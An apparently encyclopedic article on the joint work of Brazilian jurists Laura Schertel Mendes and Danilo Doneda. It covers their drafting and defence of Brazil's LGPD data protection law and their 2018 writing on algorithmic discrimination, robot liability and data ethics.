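# Laura Schertel Mendes and Danilo Doneda's joint work on data protection and AI

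## Writing a data protection law for Brazil, 2006 to 2018

Laura Schertel Mendes and Danilo Doneda (1970–2022) are Brazilian jurists who specialised in data protection, the law governing how companies and public bodies collect, keep and use information about people. They met in 2008 and worked together until Doneda's death in December 2022. They collaborated on a draft bill for the Ministry of Justice, on articles and edited books, and finally on the commission of jurists that drafted an AI law for the Senate. The ministry's draft bill was the starting point of Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Law 13,709 of 2018, known in Brazil as the LGPD.

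Doneda came to data protection from civil law and Mendes from consumer law. Doneda took his first degree at the Federal University of Paraná and his doctorate at the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Mendes studied at the University of Brasília, took a doctorate at the Humboldt University of Berlin, and now teaches in Brasília at her old university and the Brazilian Institute for Development, Education and Research (IDP), according to her IDP profile, *Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes*.

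### Rules without a general law

Brazilian legislators had tried to regulate databases long before Mendes or Doneda began their work. Zanatta (2023), in *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil*, traces the first bill to 1977, under the military dictatorship. It would have licensed databases and controlled their purposes. That bill and the federal proposals of the 1980s all failed. Instead of a general law, Brazil built up what Cetic.br's *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (2019) called a patchwork of sectoral laws, which left people weakly protected and companies unsure of their duties.

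The oldest piece is habeas data, a court action that the 1988 Constitution created so that citizens could see and correct records about themselves. Doneda and Mendes described its origins in the opening chapter of Gutwirth, Leenes and De Hert's *Reloading Data Protection* (2014), a volume from an annual Brussels conference. Habeas data grew out of people's wish, as they left a dictatorship, to know what the regime had written about them. It owed little to Europe's existing data protection laws. It was also slow and fairly costly, because a citizen had to ask the holder of the file first, be refused, and then hire a lawyer.

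People relied more on consumer law in everyday disputes. Article 43 of the Consumer Protection Code of 1990 gives people access to their files in consumer databases, requires the data to be accurate, requires written notice before anyone records negative information, and limits the storage of that information to five years. The Code defines "consumer" broadly enough to cover anyone exposed to a commercial practice, so a person could act against a credit bureau without having a contract with it. People could bring such cases in small claims courts without a lawyer. But a taxpayer or hospital patient with a complaint about a state database had no comparable code to use.

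### From secrecy to control

Doneda defended his doctoral thesis in 2004 and published it in 2006 as *Da Privacidade à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* ("From Privacy to the Protection of Personal Data"). It gave the Brazilian debate its main distinction, between privacy in the older sense, which keeps others out of a person's home, letters and telephone line, and data protection, which governs what others may do with information they already hold, often lawfully. For example, a shop may have a record of what a customer buys, and a right to secrecy does not settle whether the shop may pass that record to a lender or whether the customer can find out and object. In *A proteção de dados na Sociedade da Informação*, slides for a São Paulo seminar, Doneda (2010) summarized the change as "do segredo ao controle" ("from secrecy to control").

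Doneda restated the idea a year later in an article, *A proteção dos dados pessoais como um direito fundamental* (2011). He defined personal data as data with an objective link to a person. These include a name or address, but also information about what the person does, such as purchases or stated opinions. Other people's opinions about someone fall outside his definition, at least in principle, because they lack this objective link. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention defines personal data more briefly, as any information about an identified or identifiable individual. Neither definition requires the data to be secret.

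The second concept Doneda needed was informational self-determination, a person's power to decide, within limits set by law, how others use data about them. The phrase comes from a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court of 15 December 1983. Doneda endorsed the concept but was wary of relying on it too heavily. Following the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, he described the history of data protection as a series of attempts to fix the weaknesses of earlier laws. The laws of the early 1970s licensed big computer centres, which became unworkable once computers were widespread. By the end of that decade, legislators had given citizens rights to defend themselves. People then found that refusing to give data excluded them from ordinary social life, so the laws of the 1980s tried to make the choice a real one. Even so, only a minority could bear the burden of exercising it. Later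 laws therefore raised the standard of protection for everybody, provided that individual consent could not authorise some uses of sensitive data, and set up independent authorities to enforce the rules.

Brazil's Constitution also posed an obstacle. It protects private life in one clause and the secrecy of communications, including data communications, in another. The Supreme Federal Court had endorsed the jurist Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Júnior's reading that the secrecy clause covers data in transit but not stored data. Ferraz argued that if the data themselves were inviolable, someone who lawfully came across incriminating information could not report it. Doneda replied that interception is only a small part of the risk. A database can harm a person without anyone tapping a line, and the court's reading gave that person little constitutional protection. He asked judges to read the two clauses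 together. This does not fully answer Ferraz, because it does not say when a holder of data may disclose them, and that question is easier to settle in a statute than by interpretation.

Much of this thinking took shape in Italy. Doneda told Zanatta in an interview that he spent part of his doctorate at Camerino, arranged a research stay at the Italian data protection authority, and wrote a good part of his thesis in Italy. CEDIS's *Nota de Pesar* (2022), an obituary from the research centre that Doneda and Mendes both directed, states that he worked directly with the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà at the authority. Zanatta's account of the stay mentions ties with the authority's staff but not Rodotà. Whether or not the two worked together, Doneda cited Rodotà's books throughout his career, and his footnotes clearly show the influence.

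### The draft at the Ministry of Justice

The push for a general law came from trade policy. Around 2005 Argentina, which already had a data protection law, proposed common rules for Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Brazil's government held a seminar on the subject and asked experts whether the country should prefer a general law or separate rules for each sector. Rodotà spoke at the seminar and argued for a general law based on common principles. Doneda advised the ministries as a consultant. Leonardo Bessa, a prosecutor who had watched him defend his thesis, had recommended him.

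Mendes joined the Ministry of Justice's consumer protection department in June 2006. In 2008 she represented it at a meeting of Ibero-American data protection specialists in Cartagena, Colombia, where she met Doneda. According to Zanatta, who heard it from Doneda, a first rough draft of the bill dates from that meeting. Also in 2008, Mendes finished a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, in which she called for data protection to be a fundamental right of its own, enforced by a dedicated public body. She turned the dissertation into a book in 2014.

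In 2010 Mendes and Ricardo Morishita, the department's head, commissioned a study from Doneda on data protection in consumer relations. The study, the department's first official one on the subject, concluded that neither habeas data nor Article 43 was enough. The case of Phorm, an American advertising company, also showed that these protections were inadequate. Phorm planned to enter Brazil with software that inspected people's internet traffic to build advertising profiles of them, and the department opened an investigation. In November 2010 the ministry announced a draft bill. It put the text online for comment and received more than 800 proposals.

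Who wrote what in that draft is harder to establish. The outline of events comes from the 2010 study and the author notes in the volume by Gutwirth and colleagues, where both jurists list the same ministry post, general coordinator for market studies and monitoring. According to her note, Mendes worked at the ministry from 2007 to 2010 (Zanatta dates her arrival a year earlier). Doneda held the post when the book went to press in 2013. Evidence of authorship is limited to tributes and institutional biographies. In its *Nota pública de pesar* (2022), the São Paulo bar association (OAB-SP) wrote that Doneda, as a coordinator at the ministry, coordinated the draft that became the basis of the LGPD. At a session in his honour, recorded in Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), speakers said only that he helped to write it. IDP counts Mendes among the draft's authors.

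Doneda may well have worked on the first version of the draft as an outside expert and "coordinated" only later versions from inside the ministry. On his seminar slides from September and October 2010, weeks before the draft came out, he gave his affiliation as a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, which was the ministry's partner in the consultation. It seems safe to say that both he and Mendes helped write the draft. Zanatta's history supports this, though Zanatta had ties to both of them. He dedicated the book to Doneda, and Mendes examined the thesis it was based on and wrote an introduction.

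Doneda's role in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users, providers and the state, is less well documented. CEDIS and OAB-SP both say he took an active part in the debates that led to it, and the senator who chaired the 2026 session credited him with a pioneering role in drafting it. These are recollections by colleagues and admirers, and they do not link him to particular provisions.

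### The case for one law

Doneda and Mendes published their joint chapter, "Data Protection in Brazil: New Developments and Current Challenges", while the bill was still with the government. Although they were campaigning for a new statute, they thought that Brazil already had the beginnings of a framework and that two laws from 2011 had strengthened it.

The Credit Information Law allowed lenders to keep records of on-time payments as well as defaults. It required the consumer's consent, limited the data's use to assessing financial risk, and banned sensitive data such as health or religion. Consumers could learn the main criteria behind their credit score and ask for a review of any decision made exclusively by automated means. The LGPD later extended this right to a review beyond credit. Mendes and Doneda were less favorable toward the Access to Information Law, which governs public records.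 It mentioned personal data mainly as an exception to disclosure and gave sensitive data no extra protection.

Mendes and Doneda divided the remaining problems into enforcement and missing legislation. On enforcement, they placed their hopes in the courts and in more than 600 public consumer bodies. As evidence that judges were moving towards a broader view of data protection, they cited two Superior Court of Justice rulings, from 1995 and 2010, and an earlier survey of case law by Mendes. Two rulings fifteen years apart are weak evidence of a trend. The consumer system was at least in use, since the figures they cited show that it registered over 20,000 complaints about credit information in 2012, about one per cent of the total.

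They proposed filling the legislative gap with a single federal statute that would cover both companies and the state, with a public authority to enforce it. Most earlier bills had lacked one or both of those features. They argued that citizens were facing more identity theft and commercial abuse of their data, that companies wanted legal certainty and easier transfers of data abroad, and that Argentina, Uruguay, Mexico, Colombia and Peru had all passed general laws. They added that Brazil was not really free to choose sectoral rules or self-regulation, because its civil law tradition descends from continental European models and favors systematic treatment of fundamental rights. This last argument is the weakest, since that tradition had evidently allowed Brazil to legislate sector by sector for twenty years, most recently in 2011. The gaps left by the sectoral laws are a better argument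 for a general statute. Doneda's job is also relevant to weighing their case, since he was working for the ministry responsible for the bill he was recommending.

The executive sent the bill to Congress on 11 May 2016, after a second public consultation in 2015, and the Chamber of Deputies numbered it 5276/2016. That autumn Mendes and Doneda (2016) published a fourteen-page analysis of it, *Marco jurídico para a cidadania digital*, in the *Revista de Direito Civil Contemporâneo*, a civil law journal. They welcomed the bill as a mature text, shaped by more than 2,000 contributions and consistent with international standards and with the way Brazilian law protects the person. Above all, they defended its general and unified character. Their argument now covered taxpayers, patients, workers and recipients of social benefits as well as consumers. They wrote that automated techniques extract sensitive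 information about all these people and assemble it into virtual profiles, which others use to make economic, political and social decisions, and that the law had to provide a counterweight.

They then discussed the bill's main choices: whether electronic identifiers count as personal data, how to treat anonymous and sensitive data, security and leaks, transfers abroad, and the powers of the future authority. They also discussed "legitimate interest", a ground for using data without first asking the person. The bill they now supported gave consent a smaller role than they had given it in 2014, when they called it the instrument that gives a person control, with exceptions only in unusual circumstances.

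### The law of August 2018

According to a chronology by the digital policy group Global Partners Digital (2018), the Chamber approved the bill in May 2018, the Senate followed, and the president signed it in August, with an 18-month transition period.

The LGPD applies to both companies and public bodies. It sets out ten principles, which are translated in IAPP's *Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD, English translation)*. They include purpose (an organisation must have a specific, legitimate reason and keep to it), necessity (it may use no more data than the reason requires), transparency, security and non-discrimination. Every use of personal data also needs one of ten legal grounds, which include consent, a legal obligation, the performance of a contract, the protection of credit and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest was new to Brazilian law, according to IAPP's *GDPR matchup*,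 which compares the LGPD with the European regulation. It requires weighing the organisation's interests against the person's rights, and it can permit uses that the person did not originally authorise. A stricter list of grounds applies to sensitive data.

Under the law, individuals can ask whether an organisation holds data about them, see and correct that data, withdraw consent, and in some cases have the data deleted or moved to another provider. The law assigns supervision to a national authority, which Mendes had called for in her dissertation ten years earlier. Brazil did not get this authority, the ANPD, in August 2018. Creating it took a separate provisional measure, which a joint committee of Congress was still working on in 2019, as speakers at the Senado Federal session recalled.

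## Explaining and defending the LGPD, 2018 to 2022

The LGPD entered into force on 18 September 2020, two years after the president signed it, and its penalties followed on 1 August 2021, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Mendes and Doneda used the interval to explain the law to the lawyers, companies and judges who would have to apply it. They did some of this work together and much of it alone or with other co-authors.

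### A legal ground for every use

In their first joint commentary on the LGPD, *Reflexões iniciais sobre a nova Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, Mendes and Doneda (2018) presented their initial considerations in a fifteen-page article for a consumer law journal. Both also wrote for *Internet governance and regulations in Latin America*, a volume by more than forty authors that the Fundação Getulio Vargas published in English in 2019.

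In *Protection of personal data*, a sole-authored essay of June 2019, Mendes interpreted the LGPD step by step. The essay is direct evidence only of her own views, but it cites and builds on the case for one general law that she and Doneda had made in 2016.

Mendes starts from the premise that no personal data is trivial once processing is automated. A postcode or a grocery purchase reveals little alone, but software can combine it with thousands of other facts to sort and evaluate people. Because such records represent a person to the rest of society, she argues, any use of them can affect that person's rights. This is why the LGPD covers every sector, public and private, and sets conditions for using data in advance, without requiring proof of harm. The law's first article, in the translation by Pereira Neto | Macedo Advogados (2018), supports her view of what is at stake by naming the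 free development of personality as one of the law's aims, alongside freedom and privacy.

She also uses this to justify requiring a legal ground for every use. She counts eleven grounds, although the general list has ten. The eleventh is probably fraud prevention, which appears only in the separate list for sensitive data. In her example, an online shop may take a customer's card number and address because it cannot complete the sale without them. If an organisation relies on consent instead, the consent must be free, informed, unambiguous and tied to a definite purpose. The law's principles apply whatever the ground, so the shop could not later reuse the address for a purpose incompatible with the sale.

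Mendes's account of legitimate interest is stricter than the law. She accepts the statute's balancing test, but adds that this ground is unavailable whenever a use has the potential to affect fundamental rights, and she had already written that every use of personal data has that potential. Taken literally, the two statements would mean that legitimate interest could never apply. The balancing test is the better guide, since the LGPD clearly allows some uses on this ground.

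Once an organisation has a legal ground for using data, it takes on duties that apply even if no one complains. It must appoint an officer to receive complaints and deal with the authority, keep records of how it uses data, protect the data, and report leaks. It must also plan these protections while designing a product, which Mendes connects to the LGPD's principle of prevention. She justifies the duties by arguing that organisations have better technical means of reducing risk than the people whose data they hold. Individuals keep their rights, but protection no longer depends on those rights alone. An organisation that breaks the rules may owe compensation and face penalties ranging from a warning to a ban on processing data, including fines of up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue. That November, Mendes (2019) presented these ideas again in *A lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*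 as a three-level model for applying the law.

### Books, a journal and the courts

Doneda and Mendes also edited collections of other specialists' work. Their 2020 volume with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge at the Superior Court of Justice, was about putting the law into practice and was subtitled *a caminho da efetividade* ("on the way to effectiveness"). In 2021 they and Sérgio Garcia Alves brought out *Internet e regulação*, a much longer collection on internet regulation, in an IDP series.

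The *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* ("Treatise on Personal Data Protection"), which IDP dates to 2020, was meant as a reference work for the whole field. The second edition (2023) has 39 chapters, which run from history and constitutional theory through the LGPD's main concepts to sectors such as health, education and election campaigns. Mendes and Doneda edited it with Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Jr., and Bruno Bioni was executive coordinator. The text closed on 27 September 2022, about ten weeks before Doneda died.

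Mendes and Doneda wrote separate chapters of the *Tratado*. Doneda contributed the opening history of data protection and a chapter on the ANPD and its advisory council. Mendes co-wrote chapters on the Supreme Federal Court and the constitutional right to data protection, on protection beyond consent, and on algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified unequal treatment caused by a system's data or statistical method. She wrote the last of these with Marcela Mattiuzzo and Mônica Tiemy Fujimoto.

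Doneda wrote one more chapter, with Mauricio Barreto and Bethânia Almeida, on the use of personal data in scientific research. The three had published an article under the same title in the November–December 2019 issue of the law journal *Direito Público*, according to *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2020), a bibliography by Brazil's federal prosecution service, the Ministério Público Federal. That issue also included work by Ricardo Abramovay and Rafael Zanatta on open personal data as a basis for new digital markets.

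After the law took effect, Doneda and Mendes turned to how judges were using it. According to Cedis/IDP's *Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (2026), they and a judge conceived and directed a project that maps trends in court decisions on the LGPD. Their research centre runs it with the legal search company Jusbrasil and support from the United Nations Development Programme. The project continued after Doneda's death and reached its fifth year with the 2026 edition.

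### Article 20 and the missing human

Article 20 applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and affects that person's interests, such as when software refuses credit based on a score. Under the August 2018 text, the person could ask for a human being (a "natural person") to review the decision.

In December 2018, less than five months after the LGPD was enacted, President Michel Temer issued the provisional measure that created the ANPD. It also removed the reference to a human reviewer from Article 20, which covers automated decisions. A provisional measure has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. When Congress turned this one into Law 13,853, it added a paragraph that restored human review and required the ANPD to regulate it, taking into account an organisation's size and nature and the volume of data it handled. President Jair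 Bolsonaro signed the law on 8 July 2019 but vetoed that paragraph, and Congress let the veto stand. *Comentários à Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* also records that legislators changed the rules on automated decisions before the LGPD took effect.

Bolsonaro's government justified the veto mainly by arguing that human review would make many business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit. The argument about start-ups is weak, because the vetoed paragraph required the regulator to take an organisation's size into account. The argument about credit is stronger, because lenders refuse many applications and paying staff to re-examine every contested refusal would cost money. But the government did not show that the cost would be high enough to restrict lending.

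Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because her score is too low, and no employee looks at her application. Under the text in force, she can ask the bank to review the refusal and to give her clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind it. Her general rights under the LGPD also let her see the data the bank holds about her and correct mistakes. If her file shows a debt she has already paid, she can have the entry corrected and ask for a new decision. The bank may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination but is not required to.

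An applicant whom a bank's software has refused a loan can request a review under Article 20 of the LGPD, but she cannot insist that an employee carry it out. The bank may run her application through the software again, which will usually produce the same refusal unless the data or the model has changed. She cannot demand the loan, or a scoring formula that is a trade secret. If an employee had really weighed her application before refusing it, Article 20 would not apply. The right is most useful to people whose data were wrong, and much less useful to people the model misjudged on accurate data, for example because their cases are unusual. A human reviewer would help this second group most.

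Mendes published her June 2019 essay between the deletion and the veto. She counted the rights over automated decisions among the important ones in the LGPD, but did not discuss who should review such decisions. That question came up again in the AI bill.

### From statute to constitutional right

A statute offers little protection against a later statute that contradicts it. Mendes illustrated this in the same essay with two imaginary laws that the LGPD could not stop. One let the tax authorities feed racial data into an algorithm for finding tax debtors, and the other let the government watch the whole population without giving a reason. Mendes therefore wanted data protection recognised as a fundamental right, so that judges could test legislation against it. She thought the Constitution already supported such a right, through habeas data and its guarantees of private life and human dignity.

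In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure that ordered telephone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the names, numbers and addresses of all their customers. IBGE wanted to conduct its surveys by telephone. The federal bar association and several political parties challenged the measure in five actions before the Supreme Federal Court. Justice Rosa Weber suspended it within days, and in May the full court upheld the suspension by ten votes to one. The majority objected that the measure did not define the purpose of the transfer precisely enough or provide adequate safeguards.

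The LGPD was not yet in force, so the court had to rely on the Constitution. The Ministério Público Federal lists the ruling among the decisions that recognised data protection as a fundamental right. The court also moved away from the reading of the secrecy clause that Doneda had criticised in 2011, because a telephone company's customer list is stored data, not data in transit.

The two jurists' demonstrable contribution here is scholarship. Both had argued for a fundamental right to data protection years before the case. After the judgment, Mendes and Fonseca published a commentary on it, *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados* (2020), in the consumer law journal that had carried the joint article of 2018. Mendes and Doneda's long advocacy makes influence plausible, but it does not show that the justices took the idea from them.

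The Constitution still did not explicitly mention the right to data protection. After the LGPD came into force, *O Direito Fundamental à Proteção de Dados Pessoais na Constituição Federal Brasileira* examined whether the right could exist before the text named it, and what its content and limits would be. Amendment 115 settled the first question in February 2022 by adding the protection of personal data, including in digital media, to the Constitution's list of fundamental rights. It also gave the federal government exclusive power to legislate on the subject. The right's content and limits remain largely a matter for ordinary legislation, because the clause guarantees it "under the terms of the law".

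### The draft law on policing

The LGPD exempts data processing for public security, national defence and the investigation and prosecution of crime, and calls for a separate law to cover them. Data protection lawyers could accept that police work needs its own rules, since a suspect cannot have the same right as a shopper to learn who is collecting their information. But without a new law, the exemption left some of the state's most intrusive uses of data outside the LGPD.

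In November 2019 the Chamber of Deputies set up a group of jurists to draft that law. Doneda was a member, and Mendes, according to IDP's profile of her, was the rapporteur, who drafts the group's report and text. The group delivered its draft a year later. The draft kept the LGPD's basic requirement that every use of data have a legal basis, and proposed that the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, supervise compliance. High-risk surveillance technology would need a specific law to authorise it, a safeguard against the unlimited monitoring Mendes had imagined in her essay. Congress had not passed the draft when Doneda died.

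### Objections and replies

The Ministério Público Federal describes the LGPD as inspired by the European regulation, and the Chamber approved the bill in the same month that the regulation took effect, so critics have some reason to say that Brazil copied its law from Europe. Mendes accepted that the European regulation contributed decisively to the law's approval, as did the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to target voters in the 2016 American election. She also credited Brazilian academics and other groups that had campaigned for a general law for years. In *O regulamento europeu de proteção de dados pessoais e a Lei Geral* (2019), she and Bioni treated the similarity between the two laws as something to build on, and mapped how far they converged towards an equivalent level of protection. Brazil had a practical reason to want equivalence, since the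 European Union allows data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own.

Legislators also adapted the regulation when they wrote the LGPD. They made the protection of credit a separate legal ground and left out the human intervention that European law guarantees for many automated decisions. The LGPD's fit with existing Brazilian laws and institutions is a more serious difficulty. Gaspar (2025) credits the LGPD with unifying data protection rights under one statute, but finds that its interaction with those older laws and institutions has created new complexities. A general law was supposed to replace the patchwork that Mendes and Doneda had criticised, but on Gaspar's account it has only partly done so.

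Another criticism concerns consent, since few people read the terms they accept. Doneda had been wary in 2011 of relying too heavily on individual choice. *A proteção de dados pessoais e seus desafios regulatórios* (2019) discusses the limits of informational self-determination and looks for models that could supplement it, including the regulation of risk. Mendes replied that organisations should be responsible for the risks they create, whether or not anyone has consented, and she and Fonseca devoted their *Tratado* chapter to protection beyond consent. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because consent is still one of the law's grounds for processing data and organisations can still obtain it from people who have little real choice.

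Doubts about the ANPD's independence were harder to answer. Mendes wrote in 2019 that the law's success depended on an authority with expertise, autonomy and the power to punish. Law 13,853 instead placed the ANPD inside the office of the president, even though the LGPD also applies to the federal government. Augusto Bufulin and Marcos Alberto Balestreiro Filho argued in 2020 that this legal status made it harder to use the LGPD to defend consumers. A more hopeful assessment, *Autoridade nacional de proteção de dados (ANPD)*, quotes Doneda's 2006 book, which showed that such authorities existed outside Europe, in countries such as Argentina, Canada and Japan. This helps to explain why Brazil should have an authority, but does not settle the doubts about the ANPD's independence. In October 2022 Congress turned the ANPD into a separate public agency with its own legal personality. The president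 still appoints its directors, who need the Senate's approval and serve fixed terms.

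## Their 2018 article on AI and personal autonomy

Mendes and Doneda turned to artificial intelligence in 2018, the year Brazil adopted the LGPD. In *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* ("First thoughts on AI, ethics and personal autonomy"), Doneda, Mendes and colleagues (2018) asked how people are affected when software makes decisions about them. The seventeen-page article appeared in *Pensar*, a Fortaleza law journal. Their co-authors were Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor and director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, and Norberto Andrade, a privacy and public policy specialist at Facebook who also taught data ethics. The four did not specify in the article who wrote which part, so its claims should be attributed to all of them.

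They do not discuss the LGPD, which the president signed in August 2018, a month after they last consulted their online sources. Their legal reference point was the European Union's 1995 data protection directive, which did not let organisations base decisions with significant effects on automated processing alone unless there were safeguards. Article 20 of the LGPD similarly protects people in Brazil by giving them a right to a review of automated decisions.

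### How a prediction can harm a person

Doneda and his three colleagues start from the predictions that algorithms make about individuals, such as whether a customer will repay a loan or a prisoner will reoffend. Companies and public bodies act on these predictions when they lend, hire or hand out benefits. They rarely meet the people concerned and know them only through their data. The data therefore determine which opportunities a person gets, a point the four took from the sociologist David Lyon.

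If the data or the algorithm is wrong, other people misjudge the person being assessed, who may also come to see themselves differently. The article treats this as an injury to personality, the part of civil law that protects someone's identity and moral integrity. If the mistake makes the person lose a loan or a job, it also restricts their autonomy, because they have fewer choices about how to live. Software also violates equality when it produces different results for people in similar situations.

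A lender can also refuse someone a loan because of a correct prediction. The four did not object to that in itself, and they doubted that modern society could function without algorithms. Lenders and insurers know less about their customers than the customers do, and scoring helps them manage the risk. The four condemned only undue restrictions on autonomy, and they explained what makes a restriction undue mainly in terms of discrimination.

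### Biased data and sound statistics

Doneda and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that statistics will remove human prejudice, as supporters of automated decisions often promise. One is that an algorithm that learns from records of prejudiced decisions will repeat the prejudice. The risk is especially high if the records include race, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

The other reason is the method itself. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past. Economists call this statistical discrimination, a theory Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s. It can go wrong because the model is poor, but even a good model can be unfair to unusual people, which the German jurist Gabriele Britz calls injustice by generalisation.

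The article's example is a person who lives in a low-income area but earns more than the neighbours. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people in the area have borrowed from a bank. Of these, 900 earned about R$2,000 a month, and 195 of them failed to repay. The other 100 earned about R$8,000, and 5 of them failed to repay. The default rate for the area is therefore 20 per cent. If the bank scores people by address and refuses anyone with a risk above 10 per cent, it will refuse a new applicant who earns R$8,000, even though only 5 per cent of local borrowers with her income defaulted. The bank's records and arithmetic are correct, but it has grouped her with her neighbours instead of with people who have similar incomes.

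The four thought that very large datasets made all this worse. Nobody can check so many records from so many sources, and trade secrecy often prevents even regulators from seeing how a system works. Companies also act on correlations without asking whether one thing causes the other. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had found that people who looked up their own scores more often were more likely to default, so it counted these requests against them, even though consumers had a legal right to see their files. After much criticism, German legislators banned the practice in 2009.

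The article's other case comes from the *Financial Times*. A credit card company cut a successful Black American businessman's limit from $10,800 to $3,800. The company explained in a letter that he had recently bought from many shops whose customers had poor credit histories. Doneda and colleagues considered this a clear case of discrimination by proxy, in which shopping data indirectly brought race into the calculation. That may be right, but the letter shows only that the company judged him by other shoppers' behaviour. To show that the shops stood in for race, someone would have to compare how the company treated Black and white customers.

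Some other American card companies made similar inferences. They reduced customers' credit after payments for counselling, because depression and marital trouble could signal a coming job loss (World Economic Forum, 2018). The evidence on race is better, and comes from Brazil. *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020) tested a scoring model that researchers had built from real credit data without any information on race. Using census data and counterfactual tests, they showed that location information introduced racial bias. The model was experimental, so the result is not evidence of what Brazilian banks do, but it shows that the concern about addresses in the 2018 article was realistic.

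### Mendes and Mattiuzzo on discrimination

In 2019, Mendes developed this part of the argument with Marcela Mattiuzzo, a lawyer who had worked at Brazil's competition authority. Their paper *Discriminação Algorítmica* divides algorithmic discrimination into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical error | The data or the code contain a mistake | Code that leaves out some of the available data |
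| Generalisation | The model works, but the person is not typical of the group | A high earner in a poor area |
| Sensitive information | The system uses a legally protected trait or a proxy for one | Religion in a credit score |
| Limits on rights | The system penalises people for using a right | SCHUFA's treatment of access requests |

The 2018 article had covered error and generalisation, and had mentioned sensitive data and SCHUFA without treating them as separate types. The new classification helps show why an accurate prediction may still be wrong to use. For example, an employer may avoid hiring women because it expects them to put family first. Fewer women then build careers, and later data seem to confirm the employer's expectation. Mendes and Mattiuzzo contrast this with car insurance, where young men pay more because they have more accidents. They do not think this use of gender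 is necessarily discriminatory, because the higher premium does not cause the accidents and young men are not a historically disadvantaged group.

Generalisation is the least settled of the four types. Mendes and Mattiuzzo accept that the law itself generalises, as when it sets a voting age or a speed limit, and that every statistical model will misjudge some people. In the invented example above, the bank could add income to its model and accept the high earner. It would then estimate the risk for the lower earners at about 22 per cent and refuse them all, although 705 of the 900 had repaid. Mendes and Mattiuzzo say that a statistically sound classification can be unjust in some cases, but they give no test for deciding whether this refusal would also be unjust.

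They were also cautious about transparency as a remedy. They noted, drawing on work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others, that publishing an algorithm may help people cheat it, and that reading the code of a system that keeps learning may not reveal how it will behave. They wanted people to have a central role at every stage, from choosing diverse design teams to testing a system before use. Mendes had left the question of reviewing automated decisions open in her June 2019 essay, but they now specified that the reviewer should be a human who understands the system, has the power to change the decision, and considers whether the system itself needs fixing. They published this a few months after Bolsonaro vetoed the guarantee of human review.

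### Robot personhood or insurance

The 2018 article also discusses who should pay when an intelligent robot injures someone. The victim might have a claim against the manufacturer, the programmer or the company that used the robot to serve customers. It may be hard to choose between them, especially if the robot learned to behave in a way its programmers had not foreseen.

In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a form of legal personality for robots, sometimes called electronic personality. Companies and foundations already have legal personality, which lets them own property and be sued. A robot with the same status could own assets from which a victim could claim compensation.

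Doneda and colleagues doubted that making robots a new category of legal person was the best solution. They asked who would manage the robot's assets, and whether broad insurance might help victims more efficiently. The Parliament's resolution also mentioned insurance, along with a compulsory register of robots.

Their doubt seems justified. A robot's assets would have to come from its manufacturer, owner or user, any of whom could pay an insurance premium instead. Personhood might even harm victims if it let those parties limit their liability to the assets they had given the robot. Even with insurance, the law would still have to specify who must buy it and whether the insurer could recover its money from a careless manufacturer.

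The four called personhood a serious possibility. They wanted jurists to look beyond compensation, for example at whether a patient should have the right to refuse care from a robot. They also noted that France and Portugal had begun to treat animals as sentient beings, and asked whether similar reasoning might apply to robots. Some Brazilian legal scholars argue for giving AI systems legal status according to their cognitive capacities. Insurance does not address that argument, which concerns the machine's own status.

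### Data ethics and companies

The rest of the article is about data ethics, the study of the moral problems that arise from data, algorithms and the practices of those who use them. The four took this definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They hoped data ethics would help people understand the risks of AI and decide what to do about them.

They listed six risks. People may delegate tasks that still need human supervision, and may then blame the machine for failures, which is easier when many designers and suppliers contributed to the machine. Professionals may lose skills. If too few doctors could still diagnose cancer decades from now, society would be badly prepared for a malfunction or an attack. People may also adapt their behaviour to automated routines without choosing to, and predictions make it easier to steer them. The last two risks are deliberate misuse and bias.

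According to a footnote, all of these except bias come from *The grand challenges of Science Robotics*, a 2018 article by Yang, Bellingham, Dupont and colleagues on priorities for robotics research, so this part of the Brazilian article is mostly summary. The Brazilian authors' own work is in the earlier analysis of discrimination. They also discussed benefits, including better medical diagnosis and safer transport, and cited research suggesting that algorithms can reduce human prejudice in hiring.

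To manage the risks, Doneda and colleagues recommended that companies adopt ethical frameworks. They thought these would be most useful when legislation doesn't clearly resolve a conflict between values, or when a company could do more than the law requires. For instance, a lender might decide not to use shopping histories even if the law allowed it. Companies can update such frameworks as technology changes and use them as a basis for discussion with regulators. Doneda and colleagues also mentioned benefits to a company's reputation, growth and brand.

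The authors presented corporate ethics as a complement to law, which they said already dealt with many of the risks. They expected some ethical solutions to become legislation later. They admitted that no one could yet say exactly how, or in which situations, humans should stay involved in decisions.

### Can voluntary ethics work?

Andrade's employer was one of the companies that such frameworks would cover. The author note discloses his job, but the article does not discuss the possible conflict of interest. The ethics sections contain European Portuguese spellings such as *planeamento*, which weakly suggests that Andrade, who studied law in Lisbon, drafted some of them. But Mendes and Doneda signed the whole article, and its argument has to be judged on its merits.

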